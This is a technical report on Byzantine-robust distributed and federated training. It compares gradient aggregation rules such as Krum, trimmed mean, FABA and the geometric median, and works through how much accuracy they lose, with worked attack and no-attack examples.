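# The accuracy cost of discarding gradients in Byzantine-robust training

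## Workers, gradients and what the server tries to compute

Byzantine-robust training methods train one machine-learning model on many machines when some of them may send wrong results. A central server holds the model, and the other machines, called workers, each use their own data to compute how the model's parameters should change. The server combines their results into one update. If it uses a plain average, one faulty or hostile worker can ruin the model, so robust methods instead use a rule that deletes suspicious contributions or limits how much any one contribution can affect the update. Honest contributions can also look suspicious, and the server loses information when it deletes them or reduces their influence. As a result, the model may be less accurate, even when nobody attacks.

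### Stochastic gradient descent with many workers

A model's d parameters form a vector θ, and the loss L(θ) is a number that is large when the model fits its data badly. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient exactly requires a pass through all the data, so stochastic gradient descent uses a small random sample, called a mini-batch, instead. This gives a noisy estimate of the gradient that is right on average.

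In each round, the server sends the model parameters θ to all n workers. Worker i draws a mini-batch from its own data, computes a gradient gᵢ and sends it back. The server then computes R = F(g₁, …, gₙ) and replaces θ with θ − γR, where F is the aggregation rule and γ is the learning rate. In ordinary training, F is the mean. In federated learning, where the data stay on phones or in hospitals, a worker often takes several steps on its own and sends the total change in the model instead of one gradient, but the server still combines n vectors.

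The mean is the natural choice because it removes noise. Suppose that the gradients are independent, that each has the expected value ∇L, and that each misses it by σ² in expected squared distance. Then

E‖(g₁ + … + gₙ)/n − ∇L‖² = (1/n²) · (σ² + … + σ²) = σ²/n.

Expanding the square also produces products of one worker's error with another's, but these average to zero because the errors are independent. This leaves n copies of σ² divided by n², or σ²/n. The average of a hundred workers' gradients therefore has a hundredth of the variance of a single worker's gradient, and its typical error is a tenth as long. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, give the same law for the samples inside a mini-batch, so n workers with batches of size b produce the same noise as one worker with a batch of size nb. They also caution that a larger batch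 does not justify a proportionally larger step, so training speed need not change in proportion to variance.

### Byzantine workers

The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 allegory about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger on whether to attack. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, applied the idea to gradient descent. In their model, f of the n workers may send any vector. These workers know the aggregation rule, see what the honest workers send, and can coordinate. The server is reliable, and if a worker sends nothing, the server counts it as a vector of zeros. The model covers wrong gradients caused by stalled processes, software bugs or corrupted datasets as well as by malice, since a method that survives the worst case also survives these.

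The model usually assumes that f is less than n/2 and that the Byzantine workers stay the same throughout training. The first restriction is needed because if half the workers report one gradient and half another, the server cannot tell from the messages which half is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) shows that without the second, if a different group could turn Byzantine in each round, no algorithm could converge to the optimum.

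Against such workers the plain mean has no defence. Let U be any vector that worker n would like the server to use. It sends

gₙ = nU − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁), and the mean (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n equals U.

Suppose nine of ten workers are honest and each sends the value 1 in some coordinate. A Byzantine worker that wants the mean to be −5 sends −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine worker can control any weighted sum in this way if all the weights are nonzero. Giving that worker a weight of zero would solve the problem, but the server would have to know which worker is Byzantine. Hiding the other gradients from the Byzantine worker doesn't help much. It can no longer move the mean to an exact target, but it can still move it arbitrarily far by sending a long enough vector.

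The server seldom knows f either, so it runs its rule with a guess, f̂. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) find that underestimating f can make the output arbitrarily bad, while overestimating it raises the worst-case error of even the best rule. When f is zero and f̂ is not, every gradient the rule deletes is honest. The model's test accuracy under those conditions, called its no-attack accuracy, is the most direct measure of the accuracy lost to the protection.

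### The true gradient, the honest average and the output

Three vectors are easy to confuse. The true gradient, which nobody observes, is ∇L(θ), where L from now on means the loss averaged over the honest workers' data distributions. The honest average is the mean of the n − f gradients that the honest workers send in one round. The server cannot compute it because it does not know which workers are honest. The output R is the only one of the three that the server has, and the server uses it to update the model.

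Chen and colleagues call the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average the aggregation error. The honest average itself differs from the true gradient because of mini-batch noise, and the expected squared distance between them is σ²/(n − f). A rule could therefore output the honest average exactly and still produce a poor step if the mini-batches were unrepresentative.

Some of the confusion between the average of the honest workers' gradients and the gradient of their loss on their local datasets comes from the theory. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) begins with workers that compute exact gradients over their whole local datasets, which makes the two quantities equal. With mini-batches they differ, so a guarantee about one is no longer a guarantee about the other.

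For the quality of a step, what counts is the distance from R to the true gradient. Its expected square, the mean squared error, splits into two parts:

E‖R − ∇L‖² = ‖E[R] − ∇L‖² + E‖R − E[R]‖².

The terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance. The bias is the systematic offset of the output, and the variance measures its scatter around its own expected value. The expectation is over the random mini-batches at a fixed θ. The honest average has no bias, so its mean squared error equals its variance. Over a long run, random errors in successive rounds partly cancel, but a persistent offset does not.

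Two small examples from Karimireddy and colleagues, both without an attacker, show the median's variance and bias separately. In the first, an odd number n of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true value is 0. The mean has variance 1/n. The median is unbiased by symmetry, but it is always +1 or −1, so its variance is 1 for any n. In the second, the values follow a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26. As n grows, the sample median approaches 1.26 and its variance vanishes, but a squared bias of about 0.058 remains. The squared error of the sample mean falls as 0.75/n.

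### A guarantee for aggregation rules

Theorists needed a single yardstick for very different rules, and Allouah and colleagues supplied the one now in common use. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all vectors x₁, …, xₙ and for every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄ₛ‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄ₛ‖²,

where x̄ₛ is the mean of the vectors in S and the sum runs over the members of S. The left side is the aggregation error if S is the honest group. The right side is κ times the spread of that group's gradients around their own mean. The definition demands the inequality for every possible S because the server cannot tell which S is the honest one. If all honest workers send the same vector, the spread is zero and the rule must return that vector. The more the honest workers disagree, the more room the guarantee leaves for error. A smaller κ is better, though Allouah and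 colleagues also prove a floor below which no rule can go once f is above zero.

The inequality measures distance to the honest average and is silent about the true gradient. To get from one to the other, add the noise of the honest average. Because ‖a + b‖² is never more than 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖², an (f, κ)-robust rule satisfies

E‖R − ∇L‖² ≤ 2κσ² + 2σ²/(n − f)

when the honest workers draw from the same distribution. Unless κ is as small as 1/(n − f), most of this bound comes from the rule and not from the mini-batches.

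A second limitation of κ is that it bounds the worst-case size of the error but does not distinguish bias from variance, so two rules with equal κ may train quite differently. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, for example, adding a preparatory step to one rule improved accuracy considerably, although κ stayed at the same order of magnitude. They suspect that explaining the improvement would require an average-case analysis.

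### Discarding and estimating

*RobustFSM* (2025), a paper on federated optimisation with malicious clients, describes two common strategies: removing suspicious clients, or applying a robust aggregator such as the geometric median. A discard-and-average rule uses the first strategy. It deletes some gradients, or some of their coordinates, and averages the rest. The second strategy keeps every gradient and computes an estimate that no single worker can move far. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients, has this property. If a distant gradient moves directly away from the median, the median does not change.

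The strategies overlap. The median of each coordinate, for example, is an estimate with limited influence because it minimizes the total distance to all n values. It is also the most extreme form of discarding, since it is what remains after deleting everything above and below the middle. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) sorts rules by whether they filter whole vectors or single dimensions. It classifies the median as a dimension-wise filter, along with the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest.

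### When the workers' data differ

So far we have assumed that all honest gradients have the same expected value. In practice, workers often have different data. One hospital may see older patients than another, for example, and their expected gradients then differ however large the mini-batches are. This difference is called heterogeneity. The usual assumption is that there is a constant G² such that, at every θ, the average of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² over the honest workers is at most G², where Lᵢ is the loss on worker i's data.

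Larger mini-batches reduce σ² but don't change G². The spread on the right side of the robustness inequality has an expected value of at most σ² + G², so heterogeneity raises the permitted aggregation error to κ(σ² + G²). The honest average remains unbiased as long as it includes every honest worker.

Bounding the disagreement between workers by one constant for all θ is a strong assumption, because if two workers have quadratic losses of different curvature, the gap between their gradients grows without limit as θ moves away. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, therefore use a looser bound, G² + B²‖∇L(θ)‖², which lets the disagreement grow with the gradient. They show that when workers send exact gradients, the squared distance between R and the true gradient is at most κG² + κB²‖∇L(θ)‖². They add that when gradients are random, analysing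 a single round is not enough, and the server must use the workers' identities to reach the best possible error.

Experimenters rarely set G² directly. They usually divide a standard image dataset unequally among workers, drawing each worker's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution (a probability distribution over sets of proportions). The distribution's concentration parameter α controls how much the mixes differ. As α approaches zero, each worker holds a single class, and as α grows without limit, all workers have the same mix. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 workers with 500 images each, at eight values of α.

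Papers differ on which values of α count as small. Allouah and colleagues, with 17 workers, call α = 0.1 extreme, 1 moderate and 10 low heterogeneity, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses 0.5 to represent severe heterogeneity. The formulas also differ. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by the class frequencies, so each of ten equally common classes has weight α/10 in the distribution, whereas *Rethinking LoRA* gives each class the full α. At α = 1, any one class makes up an average of 10 percent of a worker's data under either formula, but the standard deviation is about 21 percentage points under Hsu and colleagues' formula and about 9 under the other.

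Unequal data also lower accuracy when the server uses no robust rule. Hsu and colleagues used plain averaging with no attackers, and when 5 of the 100 workers reported per round, accuracy fell to around 35 percent as the data grew more unequal. To show that an aggregation rule caused a low score at small α, one therefore needs the plain mean's score at the same α.

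## Rules that discard gradients and average the rest

Discard-and-average rules differ in how they identify suspect gradients, how many they delete, and whether they delete a worker's whole gradient or only some of its coordinates. In most of them, the server's guess f̂ largely determines how many gradients the rule keeps. With 20 workers and f̂ = 4, some rules keep 16 gradients and others keep one.

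### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues show that two Byzantine workers can defeat a rule that picks the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to the rest. The motivation for the rule is that if most workers are honest and compute similar gradients, a gradient close to all the others is a reasonable choice. The attack works because the total squared distance is smallest at the mean of all the gradients. One Byzantine worker sends an extreme vector that moves the mean far from the honest gradients, and the other sends the resulting mean. Suppose eight honest workers send numbers that add up to 8, one Byzantine worker sends −98 and the other sends −10. The mean of all ten is −100/10 = −10, so the rule picks the second Byzantine worker's value.

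Blanchard and colleagues propose a rule called Krum, which leaves distant gradients out of the comparison. For each gradient gᵢ, the server finds the n − f̂ − 2 other gradients nearest to it and computes the score

sᵢ = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², where the sum runs over those n − f̂ − 2 neighbours.

It then outputs the gradient with the lowest score and discards the others. With n = 20 and f̂ = 4, each score adds up 14 squared distances, and the rule discards 19 gradients. The attack with −98 and −10 now fails because each honest value has enough honest neighbours, and the extreme value does not enter the honest values' scores.

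The proof depends on each gradient having n − f̂ − 2 neighbours, which leaves f̂ + 1 of the other n − 1 gradients outside its neighbourhood. At most f̂ of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. Any Byzantine neighbour of an honest gradient is therefore at least as close to it as some other honest gradient is, which keeps the honest scores low. A Byzantine gradient can still win, but only if its score is no higher than any honest gradient's, which requires it to lie near honest gradients. The proof limits how far away the winner can be but does not guarantee that the winner is honest. It also requires n > 2f̂ + 2 and honest gradients whose noise is small compared with the true gradient.

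Krum gives up most of the benefit of having many workers. Xia, Tao and Li (2020), in *Defenses against Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Deep Neural Networks*, object that it hardly improves on training with a single machine. Blanchard and colleagues had already suggested a remedy called m-Krum. The server runs Krum, sets aside the selected gradient, and repeats the process on the remaining gradients until it has m gradients to average. They require n − m > 2f̂ + 2, so with 20 workers and f̂ = 4 the server can average at most 9 gradients. They also mention a version that needs less computation, which calculates the scores once and averages the m gradients with the lowest scores, but they leave open whether it is resilient.

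Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use the name Multi-Krum for this version, which needs less computation. They give the first proof that it is robust for any m up to n − f̂, which allows it to keep 16 of 20 gradients when f̂ = 4. They also list several earlier experiments in which Multi-Krum outperformed Krum, and say that practitioners prefer it.

Bareilles and colleagues study the smallest κ for which a rule is (f, κ)-robust. With n = 20 and f = 4, their formulas put this κ between 1.29 and 7.77 for Krum, and between 1.33 and 4.43 for Multi-Krum with m = 16. No rule can go below 0.33. Multi-Krum has the better guarantee because its upper bound is lower, but the two ranges overlap, so the proof does not establish which rule has the smaller κ and therefore the better worst case. At this n and f, the upper bound stays at Krum's level until m reaches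 10, so averaging only a few gradients doesn't improve the guarantee.

The scores also differ slightly. Bareilles and colleagues count a gradient among its own n − f̂ nearest points, which leaves n − f̂ − 1 neighbours, one more than in Blanchard and colleagues' preprint. This can change which gradients the server deletes, as the example with ten workers below shows.

### Finding a compact group

Minimum-diameter averaging scores groups of gradients, whereas Krum scores gradients one at a time. For every possible group of n − f̂ gradients, the server computes the diameter, which is the largest distance between any two gradients in the group. It then averages the group with the smallest diameter and discards the other f̂ gradients. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) calls the same rule "Brute".

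A short argument shows why it works. Suppose that exactly f̂ workers are Byzantine, and let D be the diameter of the honest group. The honest group is one of the candidates, so the chosen group has a diameter of at most D. The two groups differ in at most f̂ members and, because f̂ < n/2, share at least one. Now match each gradient that is only in the chosen group with one that is only in the honest group. Both lie within D of any shared member, so they are at most 2D apart. The two means therefore differ by at most

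f̂ · 2D / (n − f̂).

For 20 workers and f̂ = 4, this bound is D/2. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) compares rules by this kind of bound, the worst-case distance from the honest average as a multiple of D. It shows that no rule can guarantee a multiple below f/(n − f), so minimum-diameter averaging is within a factor of two of the best possible.

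The drawback is that the rule has to search through the possible subsets of gradients. There are 4,845 ways to choose 16 gradients out of 20, but about 77 million ways to choose 32 out of 40. Blanchard and colleagues rejected a rule of this kind because the computation it requires grows exponentially, whereas Krum needs only the distances between all pairs of gradients. The search can be practical when there are few workers. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, use minimum-diameter averaging in a system built on the TensorFlow library and describe its overhead as reasonable.

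Xia and colleagues' rule FABA keeps the same number of gradients without searching through groups. The server computes the mean of all the gradients and deletes the one furthest from it. It then recomputes the mean and repeats the process until it has deleted αn gradients, where α is the assumed proportion of Byzantine workers (f̂/n in this report's notation). The output is the mean of the remaining (1 − α)n gradients. With 20 workers and α = 0.2, FABA keeps 16. The paper's pseudocode stops one deletion early, but the text and proofs use αn deletions.

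Recomputing the mean helps because the first mean includes the Byzantine gradients and may be far from the honest ones. Once the server has deleted the most extreme gradient, the next mean is a better reference point. Xia and colleagues also work out when a deletion must hit a Byzantine gradient. Suppose that every honest gradient lies within ε of the honest average, that a proportion α of the gradients is Byzantine, and that the mean of the Byzantine gradients lies at distance l from the honest average. The mean of all the gradients is then αl from the honest average and (1 − α)l from the Byzantine mean. No honest gradient can be further than αl + ε from the overall mean, while at least one Byzantine gradient is at least (1 − α)l away. The furthest gradient must therefore be Byzantine if

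(1 − α)l > αl + ε, or equivalently l > ε/(1 − 2α).

If the Byzantine gradients are closer than ε/(1 − 2α) to the honest average, or about 1.67ε at α = 0.2, FABA may delete honest gradients instead. Xia and colleagues prove that all the surviving gradients then lie within that same distance of the honest average, which limits the damage.

The argument assumes that honest gradients lie close together. Xia and colleagues say this is realistic when workers draw their data at random from the same source and use large enough mini-batches, but that it may fail when workers hold their own private datasets.

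### Deleting values in each coordinate

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards values in each coordinate without scoring the gradients. The server sorts the n values it has received for that coordinate, deletes the f̂ largest and the f̂ smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2f̂. Yin, Chen and colleagues define the rule in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) using a fraction β, the share of values deleted at each end, so f̂ corresponds to βn. With 20 workers and f̂ = 4, the server averages 12 values per coordinate.

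The server trims both ends because it does not know which direction the Byzantine workers want to push the average. If there are at most f̂ Byzantine workers, every remaining value lies within the range of the honest values. If a Byzantine value remains, the server has deleted f̂ values at least as large. At most f̂ − 1 of those can come from the other Byzantine workers, so at least one is honest. The same reasoning applies at the lower end.

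The server may discard a worker's value in one coordinate because it is the largest, then keep that worker's value in the next, so the output is usually not the mean of any group of complete gradients. This weakens the guarantee in many dimensions. By Farhadkhani and colleagues' measure, the trimmed mean's worst-case error at n = 20 and f = 4 is bounded by 2D once the model has 64 or more parameters, four times the bound for minimum-diameter averaging. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ by less.

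Rules that compare whole gradients can accept a Byzantine gradient that is an ordinary distance from the others but has a large error in a single coordinate. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* introduces Bulyan, which addresses this by filtering twice. In the usual version, the server first runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the gradient Krum chooses into a selected set, until the set has n − 2f̂ gradients. Then, for each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected gradients' values and averages the n − 4f̂ values closest to it. With 20 workers and f̂ = 4, the first stage selects 12 gradients and the second averages 4 values per coordinate.

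Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f̂ + 3, so tolerating four Byzantine workers takes at least 19 workers. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives a variant that averages n − 4f̂ − 2 gradients, which is only 1 in this example. This is fewer than in standard Bulyan, which would make sense if the variant's first stage stops two selections earlier. Krum's guarantee needs at least 2f̂ + 3 gradients to choose from, and the last two selections in standard Bulyan would have fewer.

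The mean around the median is Bulyan's second stage used alone. In each coordinate, the server deletes the f̂ values furthest from the median and averages the other n − f̂. Unlike the trimmed mean, this rule can delete all f̂ values from the same end.

### How many honest gradients the rules delete

The table shows the number of survivors for n = 20 and f̂ = 4. The last two columns show how many honest gradients, or honest values per coordinate, each rule deletes. The first of these is for the case where four workers are Byzantine and the rule deletes everything they send. The second is for the case where all 20 workers are honest.

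| Rule | Survivors | Honest deletions, four Byzantine workers all caught | Honest deletions, no Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 15 | 19 |
| m-Krum (Blanchard and colleagues), m = 9 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Multi-Krum (Bareilles and colleagues), m = 16 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| FABA | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 per coordinate | 4 | 8 |
| Bulyan | 4 per coordinate | 12 | 16 |

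The counts follow from simple bookkeeping. Suppose a rule deletes k gradients and b of the f Byzantine gradients survive. Then f − b of the deletions remove Byzantine gradients, and the other

k − f + b

remove honest ones. This number is above zero if the rule deletes more gradients than there are Byzantine workers, or if any Byzantine gradient survives. Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan always delete more than f̂, so they lose honest information even when they identify every attacker. The rules that delete exactly f̂ lose none if f = f̂ and they make no mistakes. But each Byzantine gradient they miss costs an honest one, because the server must still fill its quota of deletions. If there are fewer attackers than the server assumed, it fills the quota with honest gradients as well. In a round without any attackers, someone's gradient is always the furthest from the mean.

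Bareilles and colleagues construct a case in which Multi-Krum keeps every Byzantine value and discards honest ones instead. In a version with 20 workers, four honest workers send −1, twelve honest workers send 0, and four Byzantine workers send 0.99. The zeros have the lowest scores. Each value at −1 or 0.99 has three identical neighbours, and its other nearest neighbours are zeros. Since 0.99 is slightly closer to zero than −1 is, it scores slightly lower. Multi-Krum with m = 16 therefore keeps the twelve zeros and the four Byzantine values, and discards the four honest values of −1. Its output is about 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. The plain mean of all 20 values is about 0, which is half as far from the honest average.

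Xia and colleagues propose a rule called VBOR that instead deletes a variable number of gradients, removing every one that is more than one standard deviation from the mean. It needs no estimate of the number of Byzantine workers, and it is faster than FABA because it makes only one pass. However, honest gradients also vary, so some will usually fall outside the limit. For example, if all eight workers are honest and send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, the standard deviation is 0.23, and VBOR deletes 0.6 and 1.4. Xia and colleagues expect VBOR to converge more slowly than FABA because it may remove honest gradients, and they suggest a wider limit when few workers are Byzantine.

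### An example with ten workers

Suppose two Byzantine workers join those eight honest ones, and the server correctly sets f̂ = 2. The honest values average 1.0. In a crude attack, both Byzantine workers send −10. In a hidden attack, both send 0.6, the same as the lowest honest value. The table shows what each rule returns. It leaves out Bulyan, which would need at least 11 workers, and includes the median for comparison.

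| Rule | Both send −10 | Both send 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −1.2 | 0.92 |
| Krum | 0.9 or 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 8 | 1.0 | 0.9 or 0.825 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1.0 | 0.825 |
| FABA | 1.0 | 0.825 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean around the median | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Under the crude attack, the plain mean is (8 − 20)/10 = −1.2, so the update would move the model in the wrong direction. The trimmed mean deletes both values of −10, but it must also delete the two largest values, 1.2 and 1.4. The remaining six add up to 5.4 and average 0.9. The median is 0.95, halfway between the fifth and sixth values in order, 0.9 and 1.0. The mean around the median deletes the two values furthest from 0.95. Each −10 is 10.95 away and no honest value is more than 0.45 away, so it deletes only the two Byzantine values and returns 1.0.

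Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 nearest neighbours. The values 0.9 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score, at 0.25. Blanchard and colleagues break ties in favour of the worker with the smallest identifier, so the output depends on how the server numbered the workers.

The hidden attack adds 1.2 to the honest total, so the plain mean becomes 9.2/10 = 0.92. The trimmed mean deletes two of the three values of 0.6, along with 1.2 and 1.4, which leaves the same six numbers as before. The median also stays the same, because the two Byzantine values are still at the low end of the sorted list.

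The mean around the median does change. The honest value 1.4 is now the furthest from the median of 0.95, at a distance of 0.45, and the three values of 0.6 come next, at 0.35. The server deletes 1.4 and one of the 0.6s, and the remaining eight values average 7.2/8 = 0.9. This filter was exact against the crude attack, but its result is now further from the honest average than the plain mean is.

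The honest deviations from 1.0 add up to zero, and the two Byzantine ones add −0.4 each, for a total of −0.8. The plain mean divides this by ten and misses by 0.08. The filter removes one deviation of +0.4 and one of −0.4, so the total is still −0.8, but the server now divides it by eight and misses by 0.10.

FABA and minimum-diameter averaging do worse. FABA starts from the mean of 0.92 and deletes 1.4, the furthest value. The new mean is about 0.87, so it deletes 1.2 next. Minimum-diameter averaging deletes the same two values, because the eight smallest numbers span 0.5, less than any other group of eight. Both rules therefore delete two honest values and keep both Byzantine ones. The remaining values' deviations from 1.0 add up to −1.4, so the output is 0.825, more than twice as far from 1.0 as the plain mean. This agrees with Xia and colleagues' limit. With ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2, FABA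 is certain to delete a Byzantine value first only if the attackers are more than 0.67 from the honest average, and here they are 0.4 away.

The result for Multi-Krum depends on the number of neighbours. With six, as in Blanchard and colleagues' preprint, 1.4 has the highest score. The three values of 0.6 come next, with 0.45 each, and 1.2 scores 0.38, so the server deletes 1.4 and one of the 0.6s and returns 0.9. With seven neighbours, as in Bareilles and colleagues' definition, each 0.6 scores 0.70 and 1.2 scores 0.74, so the server deletes 1.4 and 1.2 and returns 0.825.

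Krum returns 0.8, the largest error in the hidden attack, even though an honest worker sent that value. Its six nearest neighbours are 0.9, the three values of 0.6 and the two values of 1.0, and its score is

0.01 + 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.21.

The next-best score is 0.25. Two of the six neighbours are Byzantine, so the attackers affected the result by improving the score of a low honest value, without needing their own values to be selected.

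The plain mean is still unsafe, since a single Byzantine worker could move it arbitrarily far. The two attackers could also do more damage to some rules with a value other than 0.6. If they both send 0.51, the mean around the median still keeps one of their values and its output falls to about 0.89, but if they both send 0.49, it discards both and returns exactly 1.0. An attacker that knows the rule and the honest gradients can calculate this cutoff and send a value just inside it.

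## The noise added by losing honest gradients

If all workers are honest and draw their data from the same distribution, their gradients differ only through mini-batch noise. If that noise is also symmetric, with positive and negative errors of the same size equally likely, the rules have no bias, and losing gradients only adds variance. The amount of added variance depends as much on how the server chooses which gradients to delete as on how many it deletes.

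### Deletion at random

If the server discards gradients at random, the k that remain are a random sample, so their mean has variance σ²/k. The mean of 16 honest gradients has variance σ²/16, and keeping only 12 of them at random raises this to σ²/12, an increase of a third. The typical size of the error grows by only about 15 percent, because it is proportional to the square root of the variance.

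Statisticians measure such a loss by relative efficiency, the variance of the plain mean divided by the variance of the rule's output. Here it is 12/16, or 75 percent. With n gradients, a rule with efficiency e is as noisy as the plain mean of e × n gradients.

### Deletion by rank

The trimmed mean deletes the same number of values at each end of the sorted list, and this costs much less than deleting them by lot. Let β = f̂/n be the share deleted at each end, let x be a value's distance from the centre of its distribution, whose density is p, and let q be the distance beyond which a share β of the values lies on each side. When n is large,

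n · Var(trimmed mean) ≈ [∫ x² p(x) dx + 2βq²] / (1 − 2β)², with the integral running from −q to q.

For Gaussian values with variance 1 and β = 0.25, q is 0.674, the integral is 0.071 and 2βq² is 0.227. Their sum is 0.299. Dividing it by (1 − 2β)², which is also 0.25, gives 1.195, so the efficiency is 1/1.195, or 84 percent. The table compares other amounts of trimming with random deletion.

| Deleted at each end | Share of values kept | Efficiency if deleted at random | Efficiency of the trimmed mean |
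|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 12.5% | 75% | 75% | 93% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% | 87% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 84% |

Trimming two values from each end of a set of 16 raises the variance of the average by about 8 percent, compared with 33 percent if the server discards four at random.

A deleted value still affects which values remain. Suppose five workers send −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the server trims one value from each end and averages the rest. The output is 0, and it would still be 0 if the last worker had sent 200 instead of 2. If that worker had sent −3, the remaining values would have been −2, −1 and 0, and the output −1, even though the server deletes the worker's value in all three cases.

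The formula includes this effect. A worker whose gradient is kept contributes its own deviation from the centre, while a worker whose gradient is deleted contributes as if it had sent the cut-off value, q or −q. With a quarter trimmed at each end, the deleted values account for 0.227 of the 0.299, about three-quarters of the output's variance. When a server deletes gradients at random, they contribute nothing, so the server loses all the information in them.

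The median is the limiting case of trimming. Its variance is about 1/(4n·p(0)²), where p(0) is the density at the centre. For Gaussian values, this is π/2 times the variance of the mean. Dhar and Chaudhuri's *On Statistical Efficiency of Robust Estimators of Multivariate Location* accordingly gives the coordinate-wise median an efficiency of 63.6 percent in every dimension. Because the variance rises as the density at the centre falls, the formula also explains why the median did so badly in Karimireddy and colleagues' example, where each worker sends +1 or −1 and no values lie near the centre.

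An experiment without attackers is consistent with this. Wu, Liang and Shi (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates*, fitted regressions on 12 machines and trimmed zero, two or four values from each end of every gradient coordinate. Over 30 simulated datasets, the mean error of the estimated coefficients was 0.0948, 0.1007 and 0.1011, respectively. Averaging only four of the twelve values raised the error by less than 7 percent. The Gaussian formula predicts that the typical error of the gradient itself would rise by about 14 percent, while deleting eight values at random would raise it by 73 percent. The comparison is rough, because the method also applies a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero, and coefficient errors need not grow in proportion to gradient errors.

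### Deletion of whole gradients

Rules that keep the most compact group of gradients lack the trimmed mean's symmetry. If chance puts a dense cluster slightly to one side of the true gradient, such a rule keeps the cluster and deletes the gradients on the other side that would have balanced it. Dhar and Chaudhuri's figures for the minimum covariance determinant estimator show how much accuracy this can lose. The estimator, which is closely related to minimum-diameter averaging, averages the half of the points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. For Gaussian data its efficiency is 15.3 percent in two dimensions, 32.7 percent in ten and 42.1 percent in fifty. Deleting a random half of the points would give 50 percent, so in few dimensions keeping the tightest half is much less efficient than keeping a random half.

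As the dimension grows, the efficiency approaches 50 percent. With noise of equal size in every direction, a gradient's squared distance from the true gradient is a sum of many independent coordinate errors. Such a sum varies little relative to its size, so all the gradients are at almost the same distance from the centre. The rule chooses which ones to delete based on small differences in distance that have little to do with the direction of their errors, so the deletion is close to random. Minimum-diameter averaging, FABA and Multi-Krum with m = 16 should therefore produce a variance of about σ²/16 from 20 honest workers, 25 percent above the plain mean's. The trimmed mean, which averages only 12 values per coordinate, adds about 14 percent to the plain mean's variance.

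How much Krum loses by returning a single gradient depends on the dimension. In one dimension, its output is less noisy than a typical worker's gradient because Krum tends to choose a value near the middle. This advantage disappears in a large model. If the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in each of d directions, the squared distance of a gradient from the true one has a standard deviation of √(2/d) times its mean, or 0.14 percent for a million parameters. Even the closest of 20 gradients is then almost as far away as the farthest. Krum's variance is therefore about σ², the variance of a single gradient, whichever worker it selects, while the plain mean's is σ²/20.

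### The geometric median in many dimensions

The near-equality of distances that makes Krum wasteful helps the geometric median, which keeps every gradient. Its output R is a weighted average of the gradients,

R = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/‖gᵢ − R‖.

If the distances are nearly equal, so are the weights, and R is close to the plain mean. A Byzantine gradient far from the others would still receive a small weight. In *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions*, Schwank and Drton (2025) base a proof on the related observation that, in high dimension, the error in one coordinate is nearly independent of the total distance. They link this observation to B. M. Brown's 1983 result that, for Gaussian noise of equal size in all directions, the large-sample variance of the geometric median approaches that of the mean as the dimension grows.

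The approach is fast. Dhar and Chaudhuri report the following efficiencies for Gaussian data.

| Dimension | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 63.6% |
| 50 | 99% | 63.6% |

The loss is roughly 1/(2d), so it would be negligible for a model with thousands of parameters. But Dhar and Chaudhuri use versions of both medians that first rescale the data to remove correlations between coordinates. The ordinary geometric median matches their figures only if the noise is already equal in all directions. In two dimensions, *The quarter median* (2022) gives the geometric median's variance under such noise as 4/π times that of the mean, which is again an efficiency of 78.5 percent.

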